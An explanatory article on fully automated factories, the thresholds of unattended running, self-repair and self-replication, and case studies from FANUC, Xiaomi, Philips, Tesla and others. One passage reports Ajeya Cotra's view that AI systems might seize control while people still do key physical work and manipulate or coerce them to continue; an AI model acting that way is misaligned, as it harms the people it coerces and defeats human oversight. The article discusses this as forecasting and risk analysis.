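# Fully automated factories, and what machines would need to maintain and rebuild themselves without people

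## What does it mean for a factory to be fully automated?

A dark factory, or lights-out factory, is a factory or part of one that produces goods for a time with no people on the floor. It is called that because machines can work without lighting. They can also work without the heating and air conditioning that people need. Manufacturers usually do this to reduce labour costs, which TWI, a British engineering research organisation, puts at 30% to 60% of the typical cost of making a product. According to TWI, the practice began with workshops that loaded their machines at the end of the day shift and let them run until they had finished. Automatic feeding was added later to keep the machines running.

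Few factories are fully automated. TWI suggests that this may be because people are still the best at solving manufacturing problems, and according to IMTS, the International Manufacturing Technology Show, most manufacturers realistically aim for lights-out processes rather than wholly unattended factories. Even so, *A Visit to the "Dark Factory"* (Wu Jiangmin and Hong Kerun, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, applies the label "dark factory" both to a machining hall where robot arms clamp the workpieces and to an ore-processing plant that staff run from a control centre two kilometres away.

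"Fully automated" can mean that a factory can make its product overnight with nobody there, that it can keep itself in working order indefinitely, or even that its machines could build the next factory. Each of these is much harder than the one before, and a plant can achieve the first without being close to the others.

### One machining cell, three thresholds

A small machining cell might have one computer-controlled milling machine, a robot arm that loads it, and a rack that holds 60 metal blanks. Each part takes 12 minutes. A worker fills the rack at seven in the evening and goes home. Overnight, the arm loads the machine, a gauge checks each part, and the machine replaces worn cutters with new ones from its magazine. By seven in the morning, all 60 parts are finished and the rack is empty. The cell has passed the first threshold, which is producing unattended for a time, and a bigger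 rack would extend that time.

Some months later, the bearings in the spindle, the rotating shaft that carries the cutter, begin to wear out. A vibration sensor may well detect this and stop the machine safely, but somebody then has to confirm the diagnosis, order the bearings, open the housing, press out the old ones, fit the new ones, realign the shaft and make a test cut. The robot arm can't do any of this, because its gripper is made for blanks, its base is bolted where it can reach the rack and the vice, and nobody has written a program for the job. The arm also has gearboxes and cables that wear. So the cell does not meet the second threshold, which is to stay in repair indefinitely, and a larger rack would not help. Running for a month without a repair does not show that a plant meets this threshold, because it may not have had its first serious fault yet.

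If a second robot could carry out every one of these repairs, with spare parts arriving by truck, the cell would pass the second threshold but still fail the third, which is building a successor. A copy of the cell needs a cast-iron bed, precision screws, motors, control electronics, and a hall with foundations and a power supply, and someone has to install, level and wire it all. The cell could perhaps mill a few of the brackets. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a machine system can supply, and for this cell it is close to zero.

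The second and third thresholds overlap over long periods. A plant in constant repair eventually replaces most of its parts, so one that also made its own spares would have done much of the work of building a copy, piece by piece and in place. Machines could also conceivably skip the difficult repairs by scrapping broken units and building new ones faster than the old ones fail. The two thresholds are still worth separating because neither ability strictly includes the other.

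### Narrow and general automation

The imagined cell runs overnight on narrow automation, meaning machinery that engineers build or program for a fixed set of tasks in prepared surroundings. This is close to what industry usually means by "automation". The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* defines automated manufacturing as the use of control systems, machinery and information technology to carry out "predefined production tasks" with minimal human intervention. General physical automation means machines that can do whatever physical work is needed, including unplanned repairs. The standard is roughly that of a good maintenance technician, who in one morning might free a jammed blank, trace a coolant leak and reroute a chafed cable, some of it in places the machine's designers never expected anyone to reach.

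Conventional automation and more general systems differ in degree. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that conventional automation already senses and corrects itself. Classical control keeps a process near a set value despite disturbances that its designers modelled in advance. More general systems would have to reassess the situation, replan and recover when the task or the surroundings change. The monograph's range runs from an industrial arm that grasps a part again after it has shifted, near the narrow end, to a system that must infer what somebody wants from an instruction, a demonstration or the context. Where an application falls in this range depends on the task and hardly at all on the industry. Moving sealed containers is a different problem from handling soft materials, even within a single factory.

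The cell's automatic tool change shows that there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Replacing a worn cutter is a kind of repair, and a machine can do it only because the designers foresaw that cutters wear, gave them all standard holders and set aside a magazine of spares. Engineers can prepare for other faults in the same way if they can foresee them, but general automation is needed for the faults they didn't foresee.

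A production system may be called "autonomous" even if it automates only one function. The *2026 Roadmap* uses the word for production systems that sense, reason and act independently, with no need for human oversight even in unstructured situations. That sounds like general automation or something close to it, but the roadmap's example is a quality management system in car manufacturing, which cut production costs by 52% and inspection expenses by 78%. The roadmap expects the same methods to spread to other functions, including equipment maintenance, but a plant that adopted only the quality system could still need all its mechanics.

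### Interventions, unattended runs and availability

An intervention is any human action that a plant needs to keep producing or to restart, such as clearing a jam, replacing a motor or filling the rack. An unattended run is the time the plant keeps producing before it needs an intervention. In the imagined cell, the rack limits the run to 12 hours, however reliable the machines are.

A factory is not fully automated if it depends on remote operators. It can run with nobody on the floor and still need human help every hour. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) describes a robot system that takes apart electric-vehicle batteries. When a corroded or broken screw prevents it from detaching or identifying a component, the system pauses until a remote operator deals with the problem and restarts it. Siemens, which sells factory software, describes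 lights-out operation similarly, with people supervising remotely and stepping in when they receive an alert.

The time people spend on interventions can understate how much a factory depends on them. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot system that worked on a motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Two cable insertions failed. An operator found them during a routine quality inspection and corrected them by hand, which added about 0.5% to the production time, or roughly a minute and a half. The effect on throughput was negligible, as the paper concludes, but the number of interventions is more relevant to whether the line could run without people. It needed two in about five hours, and a person had to notice the failures as well as fix them.

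Engineers describe how often a machine breaks by its mean time between failures, the average working time from one fault to the next. It is the inverse of the failure rate, so a machine with one failure per hundred working hours has a mean time between failures of 100 hours. Being an average, it is no promise about any particular night. Availability is the share of time that the machine is fit to work, and the US National Academies give the usual formula:

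availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

Suppose the imagined cell fails every 100 working hours on average and a technician standing by needs 2 hours to fix it. Its availability is 100 ÷ 102, or about 98%. If the technician takes 6 hours on average to arrive, each fault stops the cell for 8 hours and availability falls to 100 ÷ 108, or about 93%, even though the machine is the same. If no technician ever comes, the first fault that the cell can't clear by itself ends production for good, and its availability approaches zero over time.

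That 98% availability depends on how long a person takes to make repairs. *Availability*, a short NASA technical note (Adams, 2016), distinguishes versions of the measure by how much of the repair and support time they count. "Inherent" availability assumes ideal support. It counts the repair itself but leaves out scheduled maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay, all of which "operational" availability includes. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, likewise treats availability as a property of both a machine's hardware and the whole support infrastructure around it.

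Availability is a poor measure of how often a plant needs someone. A cell that fails every 100 hours and takes two hours to fix is available about 98% of the time. A cell that fails every 10 hours and takes 12 minutes to fix has the same availability but needs help ten times as often. The two cells are about equally good for a factory with people on hand but very different for one without, so high availability is weak evidence that a plant could look after itself.

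### Why "percentage automated" misleads

Percentages of automation also hide the same people through the choice of what to count. Suppose an older version of the imagined cell had an operator at the machine around the clock, loading every part by hand. Suppose also that both versions need an hour of maintenance a day, and that each day of production takes 20 hours of outside labour to make the steel, cutters, power and machines and to put up the building. All the figures are invented.

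| What the percentage counts | Labour per day, by hand | Labour per day, with robot loader | "Automated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in machining a part | – | – | 100% |
| Hours spent tending the machine | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Tending and maintenance | 25 | 2 | 92% |
| Tending, maintenance, supply and construction | 45 | 22 | 51% |

Every row describes the same cell, and even the last one overstates how automated it is, because it leaves out the labour of building and supplying the robot. Published percentages tend to resemble those in the upper rows. They cover production but usually leave out maintenance, supply and construction, where most of the remaining human work is.

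Official statistics can be narrower still. According to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the "key process numerical control rate" of major industrial enterprises at 68.6% at the end of 2025. Numerical control means that a computer directs the machine from stored instructions. The ministry's 2021–2025 plan for integrating information technology and industry gave a starting figure of 52.1% on a measure of the same name and set a target of 68%. The rise probably reflects a real change in Chinese factories, but the rate doesn't measure how close they are to running without people. It covers only "key" processes, which neither source defines, and a numerically controlled machine may have an operator feeding it by hand all day. The plan's separate percentages for digital management (68.1% at the outset) and digital design tools (73.0%)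 have even less to do with whether anyone works on the factory floor.

A percentage also gives every hour of work equal weight. The hour of maintenance that the cell still needs is a small part of the total, but without it the cell eventually stops producing. Maintenance also tends to be harder than the other work. *Physical AI* describes lights-out production as moving human work into exception handling, supervision and maintenance, and the cost of that work as becoming a central economic variable rather than an overhead. Zitz (2026), in the trade-press article *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, similarly argues that hiring demand shifts from operators to skilled technicians.

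### Why forecasters care about the last few hours

For a factory owner, going from 96% to 100% may not be worth the money. It matters much more to people who forecast the long-run effects of AI, because of what it would do to growth. As long as each plant needs some human labour, the number of workers limits the number of plants. In the table's last row, the labour behind each cell falls from 45 hours a day to 22, so the same workforce could sustain about twice as many cells. If it fell to one hour, the workforce could sustain 45 times as many, but its size would still limit the number of cells. A machine industry that needed no human labour, including for repairs and new construction, could keep growing without a growing workforce until it ran into some other limit, such as energy or materials.

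The other reason has to do with survival. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts risks from AI, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she describes it as AI systems and physical infrastructure that can keep growing in number without any mental or physical work from people. Her requirements for this roughly match the second and third thresholds. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and buildings that their chips depend on. To multiply, they would sooner or later have to mine raw materials, make more chips and build more power stations.

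Cotra notes that if AI systems wiped out humanity before they could maintain themselves, they would destroy themselves too. This doesn't reassure her much, because AI systems might seize control while people still did the key physical jobs, and might manipulate or coerce them into continuing. It may also be hard to tell when AI systems no longer need people. Cotra thinks there will probably be a period when robots are everywhere, people still do a few scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those last people are.

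## What do people still do in the most automated factories?

People in highly automated factories mostly load materials, inspect products, watch for trouble and repair machines. In some plants they also assemble whatever is too heavy or too fiddly for the robots. The number of workers is harder to find out, because the best-known figures come from the companies that own the plants, and trade magazines have repeated some of them for years.

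Small-scale unattended production is fairly common. Michigan Public (2011), a radio network, described Midwest Mold Services, a small American company that cuts metal moulds for plastic parts. After its operators went home, the machines kept cutting steel in the empty building. One operator programmed several machines, each of which had once needed its own operator. Only part of the business worked this way. A few large manufacturers have taken unattended production much further.

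### FANUC's robots that make robot parts

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and of the computers that control machine tools, uses its own robots to make parts for new robots. Its largest machining factory opened near Mount Tsukuba in 2018 and covers about 40,000 square metres. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, the factory has 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, for a total of 52 to 78 machine tools.

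Raw parts arrive in random heaps. A robot picks them out with an electromagnet or a suction gripper and changes its fingers to suit the shape. Driverless carts carry the parts from one process to the next. Inside a cell, a robot finds each part with a camera, grips it and loads it into the fixture that holds it for cutting. Afterwards, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the burrs, the rough edges left by cutting. People used to clamp every part into a fixture for that job. A conveyor takes the finished components to the robot factory next door.

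Small stoppages matter a great deal in a plant like this because nobody is standing by to nudge a part into place and press the start button. When a camera fails to detect a part, the cell repeats the step without stopping the line. This crude form of self-repair is probably effective, since a second picture or grasp will often succeed where the first failed, but it would not fix a worn bearing. FANUC gives no figure for the recovery share, the fraction of faults that the machines fix without a person.

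FANUC also doesn't say exactly how long the cells run alone. Its description of Tsukuba gives only "long hours". FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* is a little more specific and says that the machining factories can run unmanned for long periods, including nights and weekends. A run from Friday evening to Monday morning would last about 60 hours, much longer than most workshops run unattended, but people would still be there before and after it.

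Some of those people inspect parts. Robots load the measuring machine at Tsukuba, but FANUC lists visual inspection and screw inspection as difficult to automate and still unsolved, so people presumably do much of both. The company also monitors temperature and humidity in the building, partly to protect workers from heatstroke. In its other factories, people assemble spindles for small machining centres alongside collaborative robots, which are designed to work safely near people. Workers and robots also share the assembly of heavy parts for moulding machines and wire-cutting machines. Assembling servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive motors, seems to require less human help, because FANUC says that robots do everything from mounting the circuit boards to testing.

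FANUC has been trying since 2000 to fully automate the factory that makes metal cabinets for its robot controllers. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, a FANUC paper, says that robots in the first building did all the cutting, bending, welding and painting, but handling the parts was inefficient and minor stoppages were a problem. For the second building, in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added buffer stocks between machines, gave the robots built-in vision and adopted a new arm design that greatly reduced trouble with the robots' cables. The third building, in 2016, had more automatic inspection of bends and welds.

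FANUC then renewed the first building in 2022. It replaced some cabled devices with wireless ones and installed equipment that cleans the dies, the shaped tools that form the metal. Its stated goal was "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff". FANUC makes the robots and designs the product itself, yet after 22 years of work its goal was still to need few people for long periods.

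FANUC has automated other maintenance chores besides die cleaning. In the factory for servo-motor parts that it opened in June 2024, machines replenish the cutting fluid and change the chuck jaws, the clamps that grip a part in a lathe, according to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*. Engineers knew these jobs would come up and could prepare for them, as with the automatic tool change in the imagined machining cell. FANUC's descriptions of its factories don't mention any robot that repairs another machine.

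Repairs for customers still take a lot of people. FANUC's *Service* lists more than 2,400 service engineers and support staff worldwide, who answer calls, visit customers and manage spare parts. This figure gives an idea of what FANUC's products need after they leave the factory, but it doesn't show how many mechanics work in FANUC's own plants. In Japan alone, the company does about 80,000 repairs a year and keeps over 3.5 million spare parts of 19,000 types.

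Robots do little of that repair work. A broken unit goes through an automatic washing machine and dries overnight in a furnace before the repair begins. If a spare part has run out, the repair factory finds a substitute or redesigns the part. After floods in Japan in 2025, FANUC's staff reached customers before the power was back. They then washed and dried the machines, replaced parts and releveled the machines, which nobody could have set up a robot cell to do in advance.

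### The claim of 30 unattended days

Articles about FANUC often say that its factory can run for 30 days without supervision. The claim goes back at least to June 2003, when Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield wrote in *Business 2.0* that robots there were building about 50 robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, repeated both numbers as if they were current. Machine Design's *Barely There* attributes them only to "one estimate".

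"Can run" does not establish that a 30-day run ever took place. At 50 robots a day, such a run would produce 1,500 robots. Either people would have to stock all the parts in advance and make room for the finished robots, or deliveries and collections would have to continue during the run, in which case "unsupervised" would not mean that people did no work.

The 2003 article also quoted a FANUC vice president, Gary Zywiol, as saying that the company turned off the air conditioning and heat as well as the lights. Design World repeats the quotation and says that robots at FANUC produce other robots with no humans present. That may have been true of a particular line at the time, but it doesn't fairly describe FANUC's factories now, where people assemble spindles and the company monitors the temperature for their sake. The claim about nights and weekends is vaguer than the 30-day claim, but it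 is more reliable because it is current and comes from FANUC itself.

### Xiaomi's phone plant

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a smartphone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. It cost about 2.4 billion yuan, or roughly $330 million, and has 11 production lines. The more detailed accounts of the factory mention people there, although Space Daily describes it as a dark factory whose robotic arms and sensors can make smartphones without humans.

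Huy Duc (2026) describes how the lines work in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. Machines place tiny components on circuit boards, and robot arms move up to 40 boards at a time to the testing equipment. Another robot adds cushioning and steel plates. Robots then carry the boards to final assembly, where the phones go through checks of water resistance, appearance, battery use, cameras and sound. Software monitors tens of thousands of sensors and adjusts the process as it runs. For example, it changes the pump pressure if the weather makes the glue thicker.

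Workers load components into the placement machines and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. The second job is surprising, since moving boxes of identical phones sounds much easier to automate than building them. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also lists supervision and maintenance as jobs that robots there can't yet do. Neither article gives the number of people who work in the plant.

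Xiaomi's plant has a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year, which SlashGear calculates is one every 3.15 seconds, averaged over a whole year. Xiaomi's marketing promised "one phone per second", which would be about 31.5 million a year. Huy Duc's headline says six seconds, which is Xiaomi's figure for assembling a phone from circuit board to finished product. This can't be the usual interval between phones on each line, because 11 lines at that pace would make about 58 million a year. It is also very short for the time one phone spends in assembly, given all the checks involved. Perhaps it describes a single station or a peak speed.

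SlashGear reports 81% automation across the whole production line, while Huy Duc reports 100% automation "in key stages". Both could be true, depending on which stages count as key. The two articles also define a third figure, 96.8%, differently. In SlashGear it is the share of the packaging equipment that Xiaomi built itself, and in Huy Duc's article it is the share of all the factory's hardware that Xiaomi developed and made in-house. Huy Duc's photographs came from Xiaomi, and neither article mentions a visit. Xiaomi's plant is probably very automated for a phone factory, but the evidence is too weak to show how many people it would take to keep it running for a month.

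### Philips' shaver lines in Drachten

The evidence is better for Philips's electric-shaver factory in Drachten, in the north of the Netherlands, because a reporter visited it. *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article, described 128 robot arms that bent connector wires, set toothpick-thin spindles into holes and snapped plastic parts together. The arms worked three shifts a day, 365 days a year, inside glass cages that protected the people supervising them.

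Those people numbered "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many as at Philips' sister plant in Zhuhai, China. The more widely repeated claim that only nine people oversee the line, all of them checking quality at the end, comes from a conference session in November 2012, three months after Markoff's article. The nine may be just the quality inspectors or the staff of a single line, so several dozen is the better figure for the plant.

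The tenfold difference from Zhuhai also doesn't measure labour per shaver. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, a supplier's case study, puts output at 20 million shavers a year in China and close to eight million in Drachten. If those volumes applied when Markoff visited, Drachten used about a quarter as much assembly labour per shaver as Zhuhai. The comparison is rough because the Drachten shavers had three heads and the Chinese ones two.

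Many more people work on the site as a whole. Philips employed 1,700 people in Drachten in June 2024, when it announced 400 job cuts there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (2024). Philips says it employs over 1,500, including the people who develop new products. Even if "several dozen" meant 60 people a shift, three shifts would total only 180, so most of the site's employees probably never worked on the assembly lines that made it famous.

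Job advertisements are a useful source because a company has little reason to advertise for work its machines already do. The staffing agency Randstad has advertised for process operators in Drachten, on a five-shift rota that covers the whole week. The operators watch the lines from moulding to assembly, make inspection rounds and step in when something malfunctions, either by making an adjustment on a computer or by doing "old-fashioned manual work". They also adjust and maintain the machines and help to assemble or pack products.

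Randstad also advertised for a mechanic to work on the moulds that shape the shavers' parts. The mechanic deals with urgent faults and analyses data to improve the tools, and Philips particularly values initiative when standard procedures don't solve the problem. Randstad's *Maintenance Reliability Engineer* (2025) advertises a job keeping the machines that finish shaving heads running. In May 2026, Philips advertised for an assembly engineer in *Manufacturing Engineer* (2026), which called the site's processes "highly automated".

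People also have to do new engineering work when Philips introduces a shaver with different parts. Philips made its assembly lines reliable partly by allowing very little to vary. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a page about a European research project, explains that the order of the steps can't change and that the parts can differ only slightly in shape, so each line makes one to three very similar versions of a product.

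### Chip fabs

Computer chip factories, known as fabs, have a stronger reason than most to keep people away from the product, because a speck of skin or dust can ruin a chip. In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers in sealed pods from machine to machine, and the machines load and process them automatically. Technicians still open and clean the process chambers, replace worn parts and find out why a machine has drifted out of its limits.

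When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, it planned to process 20,000 wafers a month and directly create more than 1,600 jobs, even though fabs automate almost all handling of the wafers. Many of those jobs would be in engineering and administration rather than on the fab floor, and TSMC later enlarged the plan.

### Two retreats from automation

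General Motors tried to automate car assembly very quickly in the 1980s. It founded a robot maker, GMF Robotics, with FANUC in 1982, and in 1985 it opened an assembly plant at Detroit-Hamtramck with hundreds of robots. The robots caused a lot of trouble. In the best-known story, they painted each other instead of the cars. In a blog post on the engineering site GlobalSpec, they painted themselves, but the post was written some 30 years later and is poor evidence for the details.

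GM had more success with NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota that began making cars in Fremont, California, in 1984. NUMMI relied more on Toyota's way of organising work than on advanced machinery. Womack, Jones and Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that NUMMI needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, against 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. The comparison shows that GM could save a great deal of labour without its robots, but it doesn't prove that the robots were useless, because Framingham was an old plant with few of them.

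Tesla later took over the Fremont building, and in 2017 and 2018 it tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 there. Production fell far behind schedule. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that had never worked properly. It also had trouble with a robot that was supposed to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on battery packs but did it badly. Engineers eventually tested whether the cars needed the mats, found that they didn't, and removed them. Six years earlier, Markoff had listed placing fibreglass panels in cars, boats and aircraft among the tasks still beyond automation.

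In April 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla set up another assembly line with much more manual work in a large tent, and reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June. It kept using many robots for jobs such as welding car bodies.

Both companies had trouble with work that people find easy. Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation* quotes industry specialist de Boer as saying that many early attempts at lights-out production failed because people improvise so well. He thinks it works in some process industries, such as microchips and pharmaceuticals, but sees very few lights-out factories that assemble separate products, because the business case is too weak. The retreats are evidence about the robots of 1985 and 2018, and better robots could change the result.

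### Chinese dark factories and Toyota's plans in 2026

*Visiting the "Dark Factory"* (People's Daily Online, September 2026), a Japanese version of the Xinhua report, described a night at Shenyang Machine Tool. At ten in the evening, hardly anyone was in sight. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped the parts in place. Wang Xianchun, who heads a section there, said one worker used to manage at most two machines and had to load them by hand. He said production efficiency had risen by 50%.

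The company has converted three of its factories in this way. It also uses AI to detect fire and smoking in important areas of the plant, which suggests that people are still present. At the steelmaker Ansteel's remotely controlled ore-processing plant, robots make inspection rounds and clean the floor beside two large grinding mills. The report doesn't specify who repairs the mills.

China had built more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories by then, but only 15 at the highest, "flagship" level, and no level requires a factory to run without people. A phone-parts factory in Dongguan cut its workforce from 650 to 60 and assigned three of the remaining workers to check the production lines, according to the World Economic Forum's *This company replaced 90% of its workforce with machines. Here's what happened* (2017). Fan Qiyuan, who teaches industrial robotics at Shunde Polytechnic University,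 told Sixth Tone that packaging jobs are among the first to go, while demand is growing for people who can manage, maintain or improve the automated systems.

Toyota's plans give an idea of how much a leading manufacturer still has left to automate. The company told investors in September 2026 that automating its factories and those of its group companies and major suppliers would take about 400,000 robots. Reuters' *Toyota estimates factory automation could cost $6.4 billion per year from 2028* (2026) reports that this number covers both new machines and replacements for existing ones, and includes humanoid and other robots. Toyota did not confirm that the investment would go ahead or say how many years it would last.

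For comparison, the whole Japanese car industry installed about 13,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Japan's car industry has highest robot installations in five years*. At that rate, installing Toyota's 400,000 robots would take about 30 years, although some would presumably go to factories abroad. Japan's car industry was already one of the most automated in the world in 2023, but it still had more than six employees per robot (1,531 robots for every 10,000 employees). Toyota's plan also covers collaboration between people and robots on the factory floor, so it still includes factory workers. According to Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026), a robot can do its own task perfectly and still be held up by another robot's malfunction.

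### The plants compared

| Plant | What runs unattended | What people still do | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC machining, Tsukuba | Loading, cutting and deburring robot parts, for "long hours" | Probably visual and screw inspection; other duties not stated | Owner's account (FANUC), with no staffing figure |
| FANUC sheet metal | Cutting, bending, welding, painting and die cleaning | Work for a "minimal staff", not described | Owner's account (FANUC), fairly open about past problems |
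| Xiaomi, Changping | Placing components, testing, most phone assembly | Loading components, moving finished phones, supervision, maintenance | Press articles (SlashGear, Huy Duc) that rely on Xiaomi's figures |
| Philips, Drachten | Robots assemble shavers, but with staff present on every shift | Clearing faults, adjusting and maintaining machines, repairing moulds, some assembly and packing | Good: a reporter's visit in 2012 (Markoff) and later job advertisements |
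| TSMC, first Arizona fab | Moving wafers and loading machines | Equipment maintenance, engineering, administration | Owner's staffing plan from 2020, not a count |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Moving, clamping and machining large parts | Not described | State media report (People's Daily Online) |
| Ansteel ore processing | Grinding, inspection rounds, cleaning | Controlling production from 2 km away; repairs not described | State media report (People's Daily Online) |

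## Why do breakdowns still need people?

Most automated machines can detect a fault and stop safely, but they still need people to reach the faulty part and fix it. Some faults are so rare that nobody has programmed a response to them. Most machines are easier to repair with human hands than with robot grippers, and much of what mechanics know isn't in any manual. Paying a mechanic is also often cheaper than building machinery to replace one. More capable AI would help with some of these problems more than others.

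### What goes wrong

Faults come in roughly four kinds. A minor stoppage happens when a part goes in crooked, dirt covers a sensor, or metal shavings tangle around the cutting tool, but nothing breaks. Wear is gradual. Cutting edges can go blunt within a shift, while bearings and cables usually last for years. Sudden failures, such as a burnt-out power supply or a collision between a tool and a clamp, give little or no warning. In process drift, the machine keeps running, but a temperature or dimension slowly changes until the machine is making bad parts.

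In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. If a cooling system slowly clogs, for example, the controller can keep opening a valve further, and the temperature will look normal until the valve is fully open.

An engineer who had worked with robotic machining cells listed their faults in an online discussion of self-reproducing machines. The company had been trying to automate its production fully for more than a decade. Its cells included machine tools, parts cleaners and machines that measured the finished parts. They commonly ran for six hours or more without help, although some cells needed frequent attention. People still had to deal with all of the following:

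| Problem | What people did about it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt cutting edges | Replaced the carbide inserts, small removable cutting tips, with a screwdriver | Once or twice a shift |
| Parts slightly the wrong size after new inserts | Adjusted the set-up for 30 to 60 minutes | After each change |
| Blunt cutters for rough work | Changed 5 to 10 inserts per cutter with a wrench, away from the machine | Not stated |
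| Long, stringy chips | Cleared the tangle | Every 15 minutes when it occurred |
| Chips between a part and its fixture | Cleaned the fixture and hoped | Now and then |
| Dirt on a part during measurement | Scrapped one or two parts after a false correction | Now and then |
| Lost measurement data | Stopped production and measured 100 parts again | Not stated |
| No cutting program for the next part | Found another job or left the machine idle | Not stated |
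| A cutting program that nobody had double-checked | Dealt with the resulting collision | Not stated |

The list doesn't include ordinary maintenance or the frequent breakdowns that the engineer blamed partly on poor machine design. Badly routed wires in two robots flexed too much and were damaged by the repeated movement. The company also had driverless carts to move parts between operations, but they sat unused for more than ten years. This is one person's recollection of one unnamed company, so it can't show how common each fault is elsewhere. It is still more informative than most company descriptions, which rarely mention repairs done by hand.

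### One broken wire, from alarm to restart

Machines now detect most faults and do some of the diagnosis, recalibration and restarting, but people do nearly all the work of reaching and replacing the faulty part. Suppose one of those badly routed wires carries the signal from a position sensor in a robot's elbow and begins to break inside its insulation.

Detection is automatic. The robot's controller registers that the signal has gone and stops the arm.

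Diagnosis is harder, because a broken wire, a loose connector, a dead sensor and a faulty circuit board can all set off the same alarm. A wire that loses contact only when the elbow bends may also pass every test while the arm is still. *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile of the repair trades, gives the similar example of a mechanic who detects a vibration and has to decide whether it comes from worn belts, weak motor bearings or something else. Diagnostic software can help narrow the choice, but someone may still have to move the cable by hand to find the fault.

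Then someone has to reach the wire. The arm may have stopped inside a machine tool while holding a part. A technician locks off the power, supports the arm so it can't drop, and unscrews the covers. Very few factory machines can do any of this for themselves or for one another.

The repair means pulling out the old cable and threading a new one through the arm, with enough slack to bend but not enough to rub. Cables are hard for robots to handle because they change shape when a gripper pulls on them. Nieves (2026), in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth*, lists installing flexible components among the jobs that are still hard to automate reliably in car plants. He runs a robotics company, Plus One Robotics, and argues for keeping people involved. If there is no spare part, technicians may have to make one. Ohio State University's *Artisan robots with AI smarts* describes how they combine machining,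 bending, welding and surface treatment to produce the right part as quickly as they can. The essay predicted that robotic technicians could soon do this too.

Unplugging the sensor may have erased the robot's record of its joint positions, so the technician has to recalibrate the arm. A camera or touch probe can do much of this if engineers have installed one and written the routine. Changing inserts is a much smaller job than rewiring an arm, but at the engineer's company it took up to an hour afterward to get parts back to the right size.

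Before restarting, the technician removes the half-finished part, checks where every other machine in the cell stopped, and makes a test piece. FANUC's cells at Tsukuba can repeat a failed camera reading automatically because nothing else in the cell has changed, but a lot may have changed after a repair. A good technician also reroutes the new cable, because otherwise it will break the same way.

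### Rare faults and fixed programs

A fixed program can handle only the faults its programmers foresaw, and a machine can fail in many ways. Suppose a cell is subject to 500 kinds of fault, each of which occurs once every ten years on average. The cell will have about 50 faults a year, or roughly one a week, but automating the response to any one kind would prevent only one stoppage every ten years on average.

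Bainbridge noted that written procedures for people can't cover every possibility either, so companies expect operators to fill in what is missing. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Training on simulators doesn't solve this, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

More robots may also bring more unusual cases. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) recounts an interview in which Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, argued that as robots help a warehouse process more orders, there are also more errors and unusual cases that need a person.

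However, variety doesn't explain most of the engineer's list. Workers changed inserts every shift and sometimes cleared chips every 15 minutes. Everyone at the company knew about these problems and how to solve them, but the cells had no machine that could do the physical work. Variety explains much better why people diagnose intermittent faults than why they clean fixtures.

The variety of faults also matters less in a large fleet of identical machines. With 1,000 copies of the imagined cell, the fault that occurs in each one every ten years would occur 100 times a year across the fleet, and automating the response might be well worthwhile. The designer of a proposed self-copying machine shop made a similar argument in reply to the engineer. Once people had solved an unfamiliar problem for one machine, the solution could go to all of them. But if the number of machines grew exponentially,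 people would have more and more unfamiliar problems to solve unless the number per machine fell even faster than the fleet grew, which the designer called "a hope and only a hope".

A real fleet would also keep changing, and new products, suppliers and machine models bring new faults. Nieves notes that many manufacturers make several product models on one line or change their products often.

### Machines laid out for human hands

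Repair work is designed around the human body. The tools the Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions include screwdrivers and socket wrenches for aligning a motor and a hoist for lifting a heavy printing press. Covers have small screws, connectors have latches made for fingertips, and designers leave just enough room for an arm. A robot that could diagnose every fault correctly would still have to fit its gripper into that space.

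Designers can make parts easier for machines to swap, as they did with the cutters in machine tools. Motors, sensors and cables could also come in modules that a simple robot could pull out and replace.

A machine can exchange a worn cutter in seconds, but at the engineer's company someone then replaced the cutter's five to ten inserts with a wrench. Replaceable modules would likewise only move the manual work away from the machine, unless another machine could repair them or the factory could afford to throw them away. The extra latches and connectors also add cost and can fail.

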